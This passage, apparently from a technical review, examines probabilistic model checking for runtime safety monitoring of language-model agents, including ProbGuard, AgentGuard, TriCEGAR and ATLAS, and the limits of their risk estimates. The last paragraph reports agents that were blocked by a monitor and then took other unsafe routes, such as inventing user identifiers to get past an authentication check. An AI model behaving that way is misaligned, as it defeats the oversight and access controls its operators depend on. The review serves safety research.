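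Wang and Wei acknowledge that a coarse abstraction can also bias the estimates, and that their PAC bounds do not account for this bias. They nevertheless describe the predictions as "well-calibrated", which would mean that the predicted risks match how often violations happen. Their example is a difficult left turn, where the predicted risk of collision is 47% when no other vehicle has priority and 57% when one does. A higher risk in the second case is plausible, but they do not compare either prediction with how often the car crashed, and they report no other test of calibration.

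The false alarms give some reason to doubt that the predictions are calibrated. At a threshold of 0.5, an alarm means that the predicted risk of a violation is above 50%, so if the predictions were calibrated, at least half of all drives with an alarm would end in a violation. Since 75 of every 100 safe drives set off an alarm, there would have to be at least 75 violations for every 100 safe drives. That may be true of scenarios chosen because they cause violations, but not of ordinary traffic. Wang and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict threshold and partly to estimation error.

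An operator can still use the predicted probability as a score, with a threshold chosen from the false alarms and missed violations it produces on new runs. However, the operator cannot cite a predicted 0.86 in a safety case as the probability that the agent will stay safe.

### AgentGuard: learning an MDP while the agent works

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and does not update it. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) instead applies the run-time loop of monitoring, updating and re-verifying to language-model agents. A developer lists the states, actions and properties in a configuration file and adds a line of code that reports each transition. Storm checks the properties, and AgentGuard can alert a person or call a function if a result crosses a threshold.

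Koohestani illustrates AgentGuard with RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs using 14 tools. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". Storm can compute the highest probability of a successful fix, or the lowest expected number of steps to finish. A very high expected number of steps suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop and the operator should stop it. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper does not measure how accurate its predictions are.

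Using an MDP affects what these figures mean. In the example, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Suppose the first action leads to a fix with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.2. The agent then succeeds half the time. But an MDP leaves the choice of action open, so its maximum probability of success is 0.6, which this agent would reach only if it always searched the code. To predict the agent's behavior, the engineer has to include the probability that it takes each action, as ProbGuard's Markov chain does.

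### TriCEGAR: inferring the states from the traces

Defining the states by hand takes work, and the definitions can become outdated when the agent or its tools change. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) infers the states from recorded runs instead. Each record contains variables such as the number of files written and whether the tests passed. A decision tree splits the records by these variables, and each leaf becomes a state.

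The tree picks the questions that best predict which tool the agent will use next. Suppose the agent runs tests in 50 of 100 recorded situations and commits its changes in the other 50. The uncertainty about the next tool is then one bit. Suppose also that the tests have passed in half of the situations, and that the agent commits in 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Asking whether the tests have passed reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits, which would make it a good first question.

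This criterion separates situations in which the agent behaves differently, but safety depends on what happens afterwards. If an agent commits its changes with equal confidence after a thorough test and after a superficial one, the criterion gives no basis for splitting the two cases in the tree, although committing after the superficial one is much more likely to cause a failure. Koohestani and colleagues mention grouping situations by whether the run eventually violates the requirement, which would address this but would need enough recorded violations to learn from.

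A planned step would use counterexamples to correct poor groupings. When Storm finds that a requirement fails, the program would look for the offending path in the recorded runs. If no run supports it, the program would split the state responsible. This step does not yet exist for probabilistic models.

The prototype can already compute the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure. Koohestani and colleagues suggest using such bounds as conservative indicators of risk, but both describe the best case. If every run ends in either success or failure, the two numbers add up to 1, so either one determines the other. In the bug-fixing example, the lowest probability of failure is 0.4, although the agent fails half the time. A cautious operator needs the highest probability of failure, which is 0.8.

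The prototype also flags a run as unusual if the product of its transition probabilities is much lower than for earlier runs of the same length. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 normal runs of a simple program that reads and writes files, and 1,000 with artificial faults. The prototype detected runs of abnormal length and runs with an abnormal balance of reading and writing, but the check for abnormal balance produced many false alarms. The researchers suspect that some of the inferred states are too broad. Even a perfect detector would find only unusual behaviour, so it would not flag an agent that regularly does something dangerous.

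*ATLAS* (2026) also starts from recorded runs, but uses a language model to guide the abstraction before an algorithm learns a probabilistic automaton. Its proposed uses include explaining, monitoring and auditing agents. Using a language model to suggest states could save experts a lot of work, but engineers would still have to test whether its groupings preserve the differences that matter for safety.

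### How rare this work still is

Few studies of the safety of language-model agents use probabilistic models. Of the 38 studies in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 13 use temporal logic without probabilities and only one, ProbGuard, uses a probabilistic model. The survey cites AgentGuard as the only other example of probabilistic model checking of agent plans. Its count of probabilistic studies is somewhat too low, since the 38 studies include neither TriCEGAR nor the Storm-based check of memoryless policies. The survey's main search, in May 2026, also missed AgentGuard, which a repeat search found in September.

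The survey rates the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very uncertain, usually because the claim depends on one or two studies in a narrow setting. This applies to ProbGuard's household results, which no other group has reproduced.

In a study covered by the survey, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents found others, for example by inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. A chain learned from runs without a monitor contains few or no such detours, so its predictions are least reliable just after a monitor intervenes. To predict what a monitored agent will do, engineers need to relearn the chain from runs recorded with the monitor switched on.
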